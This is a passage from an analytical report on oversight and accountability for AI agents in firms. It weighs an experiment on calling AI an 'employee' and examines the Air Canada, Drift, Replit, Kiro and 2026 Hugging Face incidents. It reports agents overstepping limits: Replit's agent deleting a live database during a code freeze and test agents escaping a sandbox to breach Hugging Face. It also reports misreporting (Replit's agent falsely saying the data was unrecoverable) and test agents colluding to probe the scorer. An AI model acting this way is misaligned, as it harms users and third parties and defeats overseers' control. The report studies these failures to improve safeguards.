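Two other claims go beyond the March draft. Krass writes that managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had done the work, and HCAMag makes a similar claim, but the F1 scores for the human employee and the AI tool were almost identical in the full sample. Rogelberg reports that the AI-employee label made participants more worried about losing their jobs, but the draft found no significant effect on job insecurity. Managers did worry more in organisations whose leaders describe AI as a teammate or employee, but this is a correlation in the survey, and such organisations may give people other reasons to worry.

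### How reliable is the subgroup result?

The headline result comes from a small group. If 23% of managers in the experiment had agents on their organisation charts, as in the survey, the group had about 190 members, or just over 60 per label. About 55 per label would have submitted documents. With so few people, the true effect on error detection could be much smaller or larger than 7 points.

The difference between the two kinds of organisation is significant at the 1% level for requests for review and at the 5% level for F1, but only at the 10% level for managers' own accountability. The claim that a job title moves accountability from people to AI therefore has the weakest support of the three, although it is the most relevant to formal responsibility.

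Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance. The public registration does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the team chose this subgroup before seeing the data. Wiles and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason for it, arguing that an "AI employee" is just a phrase to most managers but becomes credible when the organisation's own structure includes such a role.

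They also tested whether other factors could explain the results linked to listing agents on organisational charts. Daily AI use, work in the technology industry and firm size did not produce the same pattern across outcomes. Firm size was a partial exception, because in firms with up to 1,000 employees the AI-employee label shifted about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI system (significant at the 1% level). These firms are less likely to list agents on charts, so the shift in accountability may not depend on a chart, even if the drop in performance does.

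Randomisation cannot settle this, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but organisations chose for themselves whether to list agents. The comparison of labels within the subgroup is a fair experiment. The comparison between the subgroup and everyone else is not, because the two groups differ in other ways:

| Manager's report | No agents on chart | Agents on chart |
|---|---|---|
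| The firm has more than 10,000 employees | 17% | 31% |
| The respondent is an executive | 23% | 16% |
| The organisation describes AI as a tool | 56% | 76% |
| The organisation describes AI as a teammate | 24% | 51% |
| The organisation dissuades staff from using AI | 9% | 18% |
| The respondent's manager encourages AI use | 53% | 71% |

Managers with agents on their organisation charts were more likely to agree with almost every description of their organisation's approach, including that it dissuades people from using AI. Large organisations may well send mixed messages, but some respondents may tend to answer yes regardless of the question. If so, the 23% figure overstates how many organisations list agents, and the subgroup includes managers who don't really work with "AI employees".

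Besides the label, the descriptions also differed in how long the team had worked with the AI. Managers in the AI-tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may check a familiar colleague's work less than the output of new software, regardless of the label. The human employee had also been there for six months and did not produce the same pattern, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A version in which the team had used the AI tool for six months would be a better test of the label's effect.

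Three of the four researchers work at the BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's think tank. BCG advises companies on how to introduce AI, and in its summary it recommends that firms redesign their workflows, which is a service it can sell. This gives BCG a reason to publicise a striking finding without its qualifications, though the researchers have no obvious reason to prefer one result over another, since firms that want AI employees also hire consultants. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say in a summary for the institute that the randomised experiment showed that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust, but in the March draft the evidence on identity and trust comes from survey correlations.

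### A role for the agent and a duty for a person

The experiment varied only a short description of who or what had drafted the documents. It did not make anyone depend more on an agent, stop any work or take away anyone's skills. Managers with agents on their organisation charts already had experience of embedding before the experiment. The results are therefore evidence of how recognition of an agent affects its reviewers, but not of whether an agent that serves five departments does more harm than one that serves a single department.

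To test whether deeper embedding increases the need for oversight, a company could introduce the same agent as an optional aid in some departments and as the only way to process invoices in others, then compare undetected errors and the time needed to recover from an outage. Field experiments inside companies are possible. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes one at a large consulting firm that lets employees train AI agents on their own knowledge. But the trial randomises whether employees get credit for their agents and whether the firm combines similar agents, so it is mainly about incentives to share knowledge rather than oversight.

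Oversight can also be weak when an agent isn't labelled an employee. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents that sometimes left silent defects in their work. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The managers in the organisation-chart experiment also missed about 59% of the errors when they thought they were reviewing a tool's output. Even if the 7-point effect is real, it is much smaller than that 59% miss rate.

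In the experiment, ALEX-3 had a place on the organisation chart, with the participant as its supervisor. Among managers used to such charts, this role did not lead to better checking or a stronger sense of accountability. A firm could therefore place its invoice agent under the head of accounts payable and still find that she expects the agent, her team or another reviewer to answer for its mistakes.

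Wiles told HCAMag that firms should make clear that "every agent is owned by a person" who is responsible if it does something wrong. The March draft also recommends minimum standards of review for important decisions, and escalation that adds to careful checking instead of replacing it. These are sensible responses, but the experiment did not test them. A fourth group could read that ALEX-3 is an AI employee and that they must personally explain any error to the finance director. Their results would show whether making people accountable for errors cancels the effect of presenting the agent as an employee.

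### Workers who answer for decisions they did not make

Embedding an agent in an organisation can also mean that the person accountable for a decision is not the one who made it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes each and took place at work, where participants demonstrated the system and described its problems.

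The researchers coded the interviews by theme, and a second coder who worked through part of them agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.86). They then compared who made each important decision, who could challenge it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences. This produced three roles for the AI:

| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags an anomaly on a scan | The radiologist | Ways to check the output against her own expertise |
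| Arbiter | An underwriting system approves or denies a loan | The system | An explanation and alternatives to offer the customer |
| Manager | Software allocates shifts | The system, or a recommendation that everyone treats as the default | Ways to inspect, challenge and discuss its patterns over time |

Lee and colleagues call the problem an accountability-authority asymmetry. For example, a loan officer may have to justify a refusal that she didn't make and can't reverse. The bank has someone to answer to the customer, but she can offer little useful explanation. To fix this, the bank could give her a contact with the authority to review the decision, or let the customer appeal directly to that person.

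This is a reason to consider embedding separately from autonomy. Two underwriting systems might use the same model and have the same autonomy, but one sends its refusals through loan officers and the other through a specialist team that can overturn them. The first creates a greater need for a formal route of appeal. The same applies to the invoice agent if the clerk who answers suppliers' calls cannot see why it rejected an invoice.

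Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. This is enough to describe how such arrangements work, but not to estimate how common they are. The assistants were all in healthcare, the arbiters in finance and the AI managers in management, so differences between the roles could partly reflect differences between the fields. Several of the systems, such as software that recommends a diagnosis, were also less capable of acting than the AI agents considered here.

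### Written limits for an agent in a workflow

An agent can gain power in an organisation without anyone deciding to give it more. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) describes how this happens through the design of everyday work. An agent that answers billing questions starts by drafting replies. Then somebody adds a button that sends a draft with one click, and managers set targets for the number of replies per hour. Employees are still allowed to change each draft, but sending it unchanged is the fastest way to do their job.

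Holmström also describes how checks disappear as work passes between teams. People upstream do less analysis, while people downstream assume that somebody has already checked the output. Responsibility for verification is shared, but the task isn't assigned to anyone. Over time, staff lose the expertise to intervene, even though they remain formally accountable. This would explain why the need for oversight rises as an agent becomes part of an organisation, because errors become harder to catch, as well as more numerous, when more teams take part.

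The problem is worse because AI ability is uneven. An agent that is good at answering questions about an invoice's status may still mishandle a customer who says she can't pay. The two requests can appear on the same screen, so a firm that sees the agent succeed with one is tempted to trust it with the other.

Holmström's solution is a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in one workflow and on what terms. It has six parts, which his billing example illustrates:

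| Part | Entry for the billing agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer standard billing questions, instead of "handle billing" |
| Permissions | Read account records, but leave fee waivers and account corrections to people |
| Evidence | Cite the invoice, account status and an approved article before sending a reply |
| Escalation | Stop if records conflict or the customer mentions hardship or fraud |
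| Autonomy tier | Draft replies at first, and send standard ones later if performance holds up |
| Recertification | Approve the agent again after a change of model, prompt or policy, or after an incident |

The agent's autonomy has three tiers. At the first, the advisory tier, a person sends every reply. At the second, the agent sends standard replies if the evidence is complete and there is no reason to escalate. At the third, it can close a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, while people monitor it and can withdraw its authority.

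The manager of the workflow is responsible for the contract because she is closest to the consequences. Technical staff test the agent, and legal, risk and security staff review the terms. A senior business owner must approve the tier before the agent can change records or write to customers. Holmström considers a capable agent without clear terms the most dangerous situation, because its usefulness encourages the firm to expand the agent's role before anybody has set limits.

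Casual use needs no contract if the user substantially reviews the result and the AI receives no authority from the organisation. A recurring business workflow needs a contract. For safety-critical or irreversible actions, the firm needs further testing and controls as well as a contract. Holmström's practical test is whether the AI's output can become an action of the organisation without substantial human rework.

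This test supports a threshold more than a steady rise in need, because its result is the same whether one department or five rely on the billing agent. Most of the contract also concerns autonomy and access, so a firm might need it for reasons that have little to do with embedding. Holmström's examples of events that should trigger a new approval include a changed prompt and a new integration, but not another department starting to depend on the agent. A firm could easily add that trigger and probably should, since an error rate that one department can tolerate might be unacceptable to the treasurer.

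The proposal is conceptual, and the billing agent is an illustration. There is no comparison of firms with and without delegation contracts, so it is unclear whether the contracts reduce errors or just add paperwork. Oversight can also weaken despite a contract meant to prevent this. The workflow manager could keep the record current by signing the annual renewal without checking how often staff override the agent.

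### Can embedding make an agent safer?

Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with employees. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that firms should manage agents more like staff than like new software. Each agent would have a set role with limits and a person clearly accountable for it, and the firm would regularly assess its work. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* reports a similar argument from Harvard Business Review, that businesses need dedicated roles for people who supervise agents as they would employees.

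On this view, embedding an agent in an organisation brings it under controls that don't apply to stand-alone use. Suppose a clerk privately uses a general-purpose agent to fill in payment forms. Her manager doesn't know about it, the firm keeps no record of what it did, and no colleague sees its work. If the firm adopts the agent officially, it can assign the agent an owner, limit its account and include it in the monthly audit.

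The makers of stand-alone agents rely heavily on the user for oversight. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control". The agent asks for permission before consequential actions, and the user can interrupt it. A clerk who uses such an agent at work is therefore its operator, reviewer and owner at once, a concentration of duties that firms try to avoid in their payment systems. She also has little reason to report a mistake if she wasn't supposed to use the agent.

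The organisation-chart experiment does not refute this view, because it gave ALEX-3 a title and a supervisor but none of the evaluation, boundaries or explicit accountability that Fuller recommends. It is evidence against the idea that recognition alone improves oversight. Managers whose organisations list agents on charts were slightly more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%), but when they reviewed what they thought was a tool's output, they did no better than other managers.

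Embedding an agent in a firm might lower the need for additional oversight per task but raise it for the firm as a whole. In a hypothetical firm, a clerk's private agent handles 500 invoices a year with an error rate of 1%, and nobody else checks them, so five errors get through. An official agent with the same error rate handles 10,000 invoices a year and makes 100 errors, but the firm's existing monthly checks catch 80 of them. The official agent leaves uncaught errors in 0.2% of its invoices, compared with 1% for the private agent, but the firm has 20 uncaught errors instead of five. There seem to be no studies comparing the harm from official and private use.

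Embedding can make an agent safer or riskier, depending on the kind of embedding. Bringing a hidden agent into the accounts department's normal checks probably makes it safer, especially if the checkers don't rely on the agent's own entries. Letting another department depend on it adds no such check, and may remove one if that department's clerks stop keeping their own records. A title on the organisation chart doesn't itself add or remove checks, and it helps only if the person above the agent has a duty to answer for it and enough time to check its work.

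## What do failures of agents used by companies show?

The people responsible for an agent may lack the time, knowledge or authority to prevent its mistakes. We can examine this through four incidents: a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, a theft of data through the chat product Drift, the deletion of a database by Replit's coding agent, and an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) involving the coding agent Kiro.

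| Incident | Autonomy | Tool access | Embedding | Responsibility beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Low: it answered customers' questions | Apparently none beyond showing text and links | Part of the airline's public website | No known owner |
| Drift, 2025 | Low: it chatted with website visitors | Keys to customers' sales records, and sometimes to email | Part of the sales work of many companies | Salesloft ran the product, and each customer chose its connections |
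| Replit, 2025 | High: it wrote and ran code between instructions | It could delete live data | Shallow: one founder's trial | The user was both owner and reviewer |
| Kiro, 2025 | Apparently high, though the settings are unknown | An engineer's permissions on a live system | Part of AWS's software development | Normally a second person approves changes |

The incidents differ in autonomy, tool access and organisational embedding, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one property. We know of them only because something went wrong, so they, like incident collections, cannot show how often agents fail or how well controls work. But a detailed record can show which control was missing and whether it could have prevented that harm.

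### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided a C$880 dispute between the airline and a passenger, Jake Moffatt. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip.

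Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied within the 90 days and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay. A year later, Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The ruling contains two adding errors of C$10 each, and the damages should have been C$20 higher.)

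The case was an ordinary claim of negligent misrepresentation, in which a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

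There was therefore no responsibility gap in law, at least for the company as a whole. But the ruling does not identify anyone at the airline who had to explain the wrong answer to a superior, or establish whether Air Canada ever corrected the chatbot.

The case also shows a weakness in the usual measure of autonomy. By that measure, the chatbot had little autonomy, because a person took part in every exchange and made every booking. But that person was a customer, who knew less about the refund policy than anybody at the airline, and nobody at Air Canada checked the chatbot's answers. A firm assessing an agent's autonomy should therefore ask whether the person involved works for the firm and can recognise an error.

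Commentators disagree somewhat about the importance of the ruling. Sookman (2024) regards it as a milestone, though an incremental one, since earlier law had dealt with automated tools that people programmed in advance. In a message to a mailing list, the law academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A better-prepared company might have done better. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of proof.

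The ruling is also not good evidence about the reliability of AI, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or an employee may have typed it into a fixed script. The difference matters for prevention, because proofreading a script once would catch a mistake in it, whereas a language model could answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

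### The theft of data through Drift

Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is a chat product that companies put on their websites. It can connect to their other systems, such as the sales and support records that many keep with the cloud company Salesforce. In August 2025, an intruder who had entered Salesloft's systems months earlier stole the digital keys to these connections and used them to copy customers' data.

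Attackers copied data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's security researchers. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the keys Drift was using. Cloudflare, an internet-services company, was one of hundreds of companies affected. It found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious activity involving them.

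The intruder could use Drift's keys without involving the chatbot, so the chatbot's autonomy played no part in the harm. A product with no AI but the same keys would have been just as dangerous. The breach is therefore not evidence that AI agents behave badly, but it does show that an agent's credentials create a risk even when the agent never misuses them. A firm that reviews only an agent's behaviour will miss that risk.

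Salesloft's more agentic products were unaffected. Salesloft told customers in its *Trust Center*, a page with its statements on the incident, that its AI agents for researching accounts and personalising emails would keep working on data they had already received. Ranking the products by autonomy would probably have placed these agents above the website chatbot and directed attention to the wrong product.

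The response to the breach disrupted other work. As a precaution, Salesforce disconnected all of Salesloft's products, although investigators had found no malicious activity in the main Salesloft platform. Customers could still make calls and send emails, but the platform stopped recording these activities in Salesforce, and its sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesloft also took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. This illustrates one part of the embedding claim, that switching off a product causes more disruption when more work depends on it. The companies did not publish what the interruption cost.

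Responsibility was spread across several organisations. Salesloft held the keys, Salesforce could block them, and each customer had decided what to connect. Salesloft could cancel the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had set up their own connections had to cancel those themselves in each outside service. Someone at each customer therefore had to know which connections existed.

That person also needed accurate information from the supplier. Salesloft first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also reached email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all its connections as potentially compromised. A firm that relied on the earlier statement could have left its other keys active in the meantime.

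Cloudflare apologised to its customers and took responsibility for using its supplier's software: "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use." According to Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce*, the company removed all Salesloft software, set new rules for replacing credentials and began to reconnect outside services under stricter controls. Salesloft replaced its credentials, improved its logs and limited each function to the privileges it needs.

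It is harder to say which of Salesloft's internal controls failed. After the company's update of 6 September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder first gained access. The investigation's final summary lists many repairs but leaves out who at Salesloft was responsible for the keys and whether anyone had reviewed them. Salesloft also paid the security firm Mandiant to carry out that investigation. Mandiant had reasons to be accurate, since many other companies were examining the breach, but it was not a regulator with a duty to assign fault.

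### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a service where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it to build an app for a database of business contacts. The University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a repost of a press article, reports that he had worked with the agent for nine days and kept the app and its database entirely on Replit. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

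SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent received both instructions as text, just as it would a request to change the colour of a button, and it still had the access it needed to delete the data.

The agent later told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, which was untrue. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either fabricated its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that he could still save. A person investigating an agent's failure therefore needs a source of information other than the agent.

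Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A language model can produce a plausible explanation when a user asks for one, whether or not it describes what caused the action. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent rated the damage at 95 out of 100 when asked. This rating was not a measurement, and the data turned out to be recoverable. The messages are good evidence that the agent gave its user false information, but poor evidence of a motive such as concealment.

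Sources disagree about how severe the data loss was. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss. Kumar and colleagues cite the case as an example of real data loss. But Lemkin wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked after all. A researcher who relied on the OECD's entry alone would overstate the severity of the incident.

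Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the failure was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and, as NDTV reports, promised a postmortem to determine what had happened. Replit also began separating the database an agent uses during development from the one that holds live data. Other measures included better rollback and a mode in which the agent can help users plan changes but cannot change the live software.

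Before the incident, Lemkin had been the agent's user, owner and reviewer. He had the authority to order a freeze, but only Replit could enforce it by changing what the agent could access. Masad implicitly accepted this by changing the product rather than advising customers to write clearer instructions.

Most of the public evidence comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad. The deletion is well supported, since Masad confirmed it even though it embarrassed his company. The exact order of events is less certain without an independent log.

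### Kiro and the AWS outage

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025 and both sells it and uses it internally. In mid-December, AWS had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, linked the interruption to Kiro, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon rejected that explanation in a statement.

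| Question | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role led to a service interruption |
| How serious was it? | The interruption lasted 13 hours | It was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries |
| Why did it happen? | The AI tool had its operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve the changes | An engineer had broader permissions than expected, so the cause was user error |
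| Did AI matter? | A senior employee called two such outages "entirely foreseeable" | The involvement of AI was a coincidence, and any tool or manual action could have had the same result |

Both accounts include an engineer with extensive permissions and a missing control on changes to a live system, so they agree on more than Amazon's reply suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It also gives no duration, so the figure of 13 hours rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

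They disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show how likely an engineer would have been to choose that solution. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it published no figures that would let outsiders check this. The broad permissions and Kiro's choice may both have been necessary for the outage, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

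"User error" also leaves it unclear who made the error. If the engineer had broader permissions than expected, somebody else may have configured the role, and the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could do with it. Blaming the engineer would then make them a moral crumple zone. Amazon spoke only as a company and did not say who owned the role.

The public accounts support the claim that Kiro acted where a safeguard didn't apply, but not the stronger claim that it evaded one. The newspaper reported that the engineers involved did not require a second person's approval, which they normally would have. Wang and colleagues go further and write that Kiro "bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes". The difference matters because an agent that defeats a working check is a much more alarming problem than one that acts where the check doesn't apply.

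It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for approval before it acted. Amazon told The Decoder, in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default and that users configure which actions it may take. The engineer may have allowed Kiro to act without asking, or may have consented when it asked. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" suggests the former, but that employee was describing two outages together, and no published log shows which happened.

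The existence of the other outage is disputed. Employees told the Financial Times that it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error had caused both incidents and that this one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements can both be true if the event affected only internal systems or another part of Amazon, but the company did not say which.

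After the December incident, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. These measures suggest that AWS considered its existing controls inadequate, whatever the role of AI. The Decoder thinks they fit poorly with Amazon's explanation of simple user error, but the two are compatible, since peer review can also catch human mistakes.

A similar dispute later arose over Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS. Its website and app failed for nearly six hours in March 2026. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times article copied on The Mail Archive, reported that, according to a briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers needed approval from engineers senior to them for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents under discussion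 related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI.

A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting. Amazon may have been correcting a mistaken first diagnosis or protecting the reputation of its tools. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether the approval rule existed, so they cannot judge whether it worked.

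### Would narrower permissions have helped?

Narrower permissions would have made the largest difference at Replit and AWS. If Replit's agent had only had access to a development database, the live data would have survived even if the agent had ignored every instruction. The simulation of this incident by Wang, Alam and colleagues supports this, since the models never wiped live records when the tests used a temporary database. Amazon's own explanation of the Kiro incident also supports narrower permissions, because a role without permission to delete the live environment would have blocked the deletion.

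In the Drift case, narrower permissions would not have stopped the intruder from stealing keys, but they would have limited what the keys could open. In Google's case, for example, the intruder could reach only the email accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not the rest of a company's accounts. The number of affected accounts was small, but this may also be because the intruder was more interested in Salesforce data, so it does not measure how much the restriction helped. In a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, Cloudflare similarly said that firms need to monitor third-party tools and carefully limit what they can access.

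Least privilege would have helped little in the Air Canada case, because the chatbot apparently had no power to book or refund anything. The airline could have restricted it to showing the official policy page instead of summarising the policy. A review of the chatbot's software permissions would not have revealed the need for this limit on what it could say on the company's behalf.

### Would an approval step have helped?

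Lemkin had asked for an approval step but had no way to enforce it. The agent could proceed without him, so his instruction was not a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. If the software had stopped before the deletion and shown him the command, he would almost certainly have rejected it, since he had just ordered a freeze.

It is harder to predict whether a review would have prevented the deletion at AWS. A second engineer might have noticed that Kiro was about to delete an environment that customers depended on, or she might have trusted her colleague and approved the change in a few seconds, especially if the proposal described it as a routine repair. The outcome would have depended on what she saw and how much time she had. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that even Amazon's internal Kiro users have not always had colleagues review the agent's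 output, so the absence of a reviewer may not have been unusual.

An approval step inside Drift would not have stopped the intruder, who was not using the chatbot. A limit on large exports, set by the customer or by Salesforce, might have helped, since the copying went on for at least ten days. Having an employee approve every answer would defeat the purpose of Air Canada's chatbot. But if the answer came from a script, somebody who knew the refund rules could have approved it once before publication.

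These differences are consistent with a broader finding by Wang and colleagues that an approval checkpoint would miss some of the failures in their collection. A firm has to place the checkpoint where the harmful action happens. In the Drift breach, the harmful action was the export from Salesforce rather than the conversation on the website.

### Would a named owner have helped?

Replit's case most clearly shows the risk of relying on an owner alone. Lemkin was present, understood the danger and had given the right order, but he couldn't change the agent's access to the live database. An owner at Replit with the power to change it could have separated the databases before any customer lost data. The company separated them within days of the deletion, so the change was apparently not very difficult technically.

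At AWS, someone responsible for the engineer's access role could have compared its actual permissions with the intended ones. This is speculative, because Amazon has not explained how the role became misconfigured. Someone may already have been responsible for it and missed the mistake, in which case a second check would have helped more than making someone responsible.

For Drift's customers, an owner would have been most useful after the theft. A company with a list of every system connected to Drift, and an owner with the authority to disconnect them, could have cancelled its keys within an hour of Google's wider warning on 28 August. A company that had to ask each department what it used might have needed days. Neither could have retrieved the data that the intruder had copied before 20 August. To prevent some of that loss, the owner would also have had to watch the logs for unusual exports.

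An owner could have helped Air Canada before and after its chatbot gave the wrong answer. Before, the person responsible for the bereavement policy could have checked that the chatbot and the website gave the same rule. Afterwards, an employee recognised the mistake in February 2023, and an owner with the authority to refund a few hundred dollars could have ended the dispute that week. It is unclear from the ruling whether Air Canada had such an owner, and it may have had one who chose to refuse.

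## What do the 2026 breaches by AI laboratories' agents show?

Air Canada's chatbot and Replit's coding agent harmed customers of the companies that ran them. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were training or testing got into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to work with them. These agents had high autonomy and powerful tools but no role in the organisations they harmed, so they do not fit easily with the claim that the need for oversight and accountability grows as agents become more embedded in organisations.

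| Who ran the agents | Their task | Internet access | Whom they harmed or targeted | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Cybersecurity exercises | Closed, but the agents found a way out | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, June | Research on medical spending | Apparently allowed | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Anthropic, from April | Cybersecurity exercises | Open by mistake | Three organisations | Anthropic, in a later review |
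| UK AI Security Institute, July | A cybersecurity exercise | Open on purpose | An open-source project and its maintainers | The institute's security team |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities. For protection, it relied mainly on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access.

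OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they shared a service for installing software and began leaving each other messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the service they used as a message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

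According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, ExploitGym's 898 exercises include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, this led them deep into Hugging Face's live systems, where they copied four private code repositories, although nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

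The two accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to steal solutions, whereas METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would have done little to prevent the attack, but removing the impossible exercises might have helped a lot.

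The attack also shows that withholding credentials from an agent protects a firm only if the agent can't find others. OpenAI had given the agents no Hugging Face accounts, but they found login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. A list of the tools and permissions OpenAI had granted would therefore have understated what the agents could do.

### Warnings before the attack

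OpenAI had monitoring in place, and it produced several warnings:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there was forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
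| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the software service | Staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Something unusual was happening in OpenAI's own research systems | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The restart on 7 July mattered more than the decision of 27 June, although the June decision looks the worst in hindsight. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents responsible came from runs that OpenAI launched later. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the public internet through another weakness. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart or explain why it came so soon.

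The responders had found the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI reports that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. The failure was therefore partly one of escalation, because the people who knew about the board were not the ones with the authority to keep the tests closed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

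Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company a day later as a customer worried about its own data. The intrusion was linked to OpenAI's agents only because they had also attacked OpenAI's systems. While investigating that attack, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July.

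### How independent was the investigation?

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see.

OpenAI set the period METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Fortune (2026) reports that the period ran from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the start, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. METR also had so much data that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

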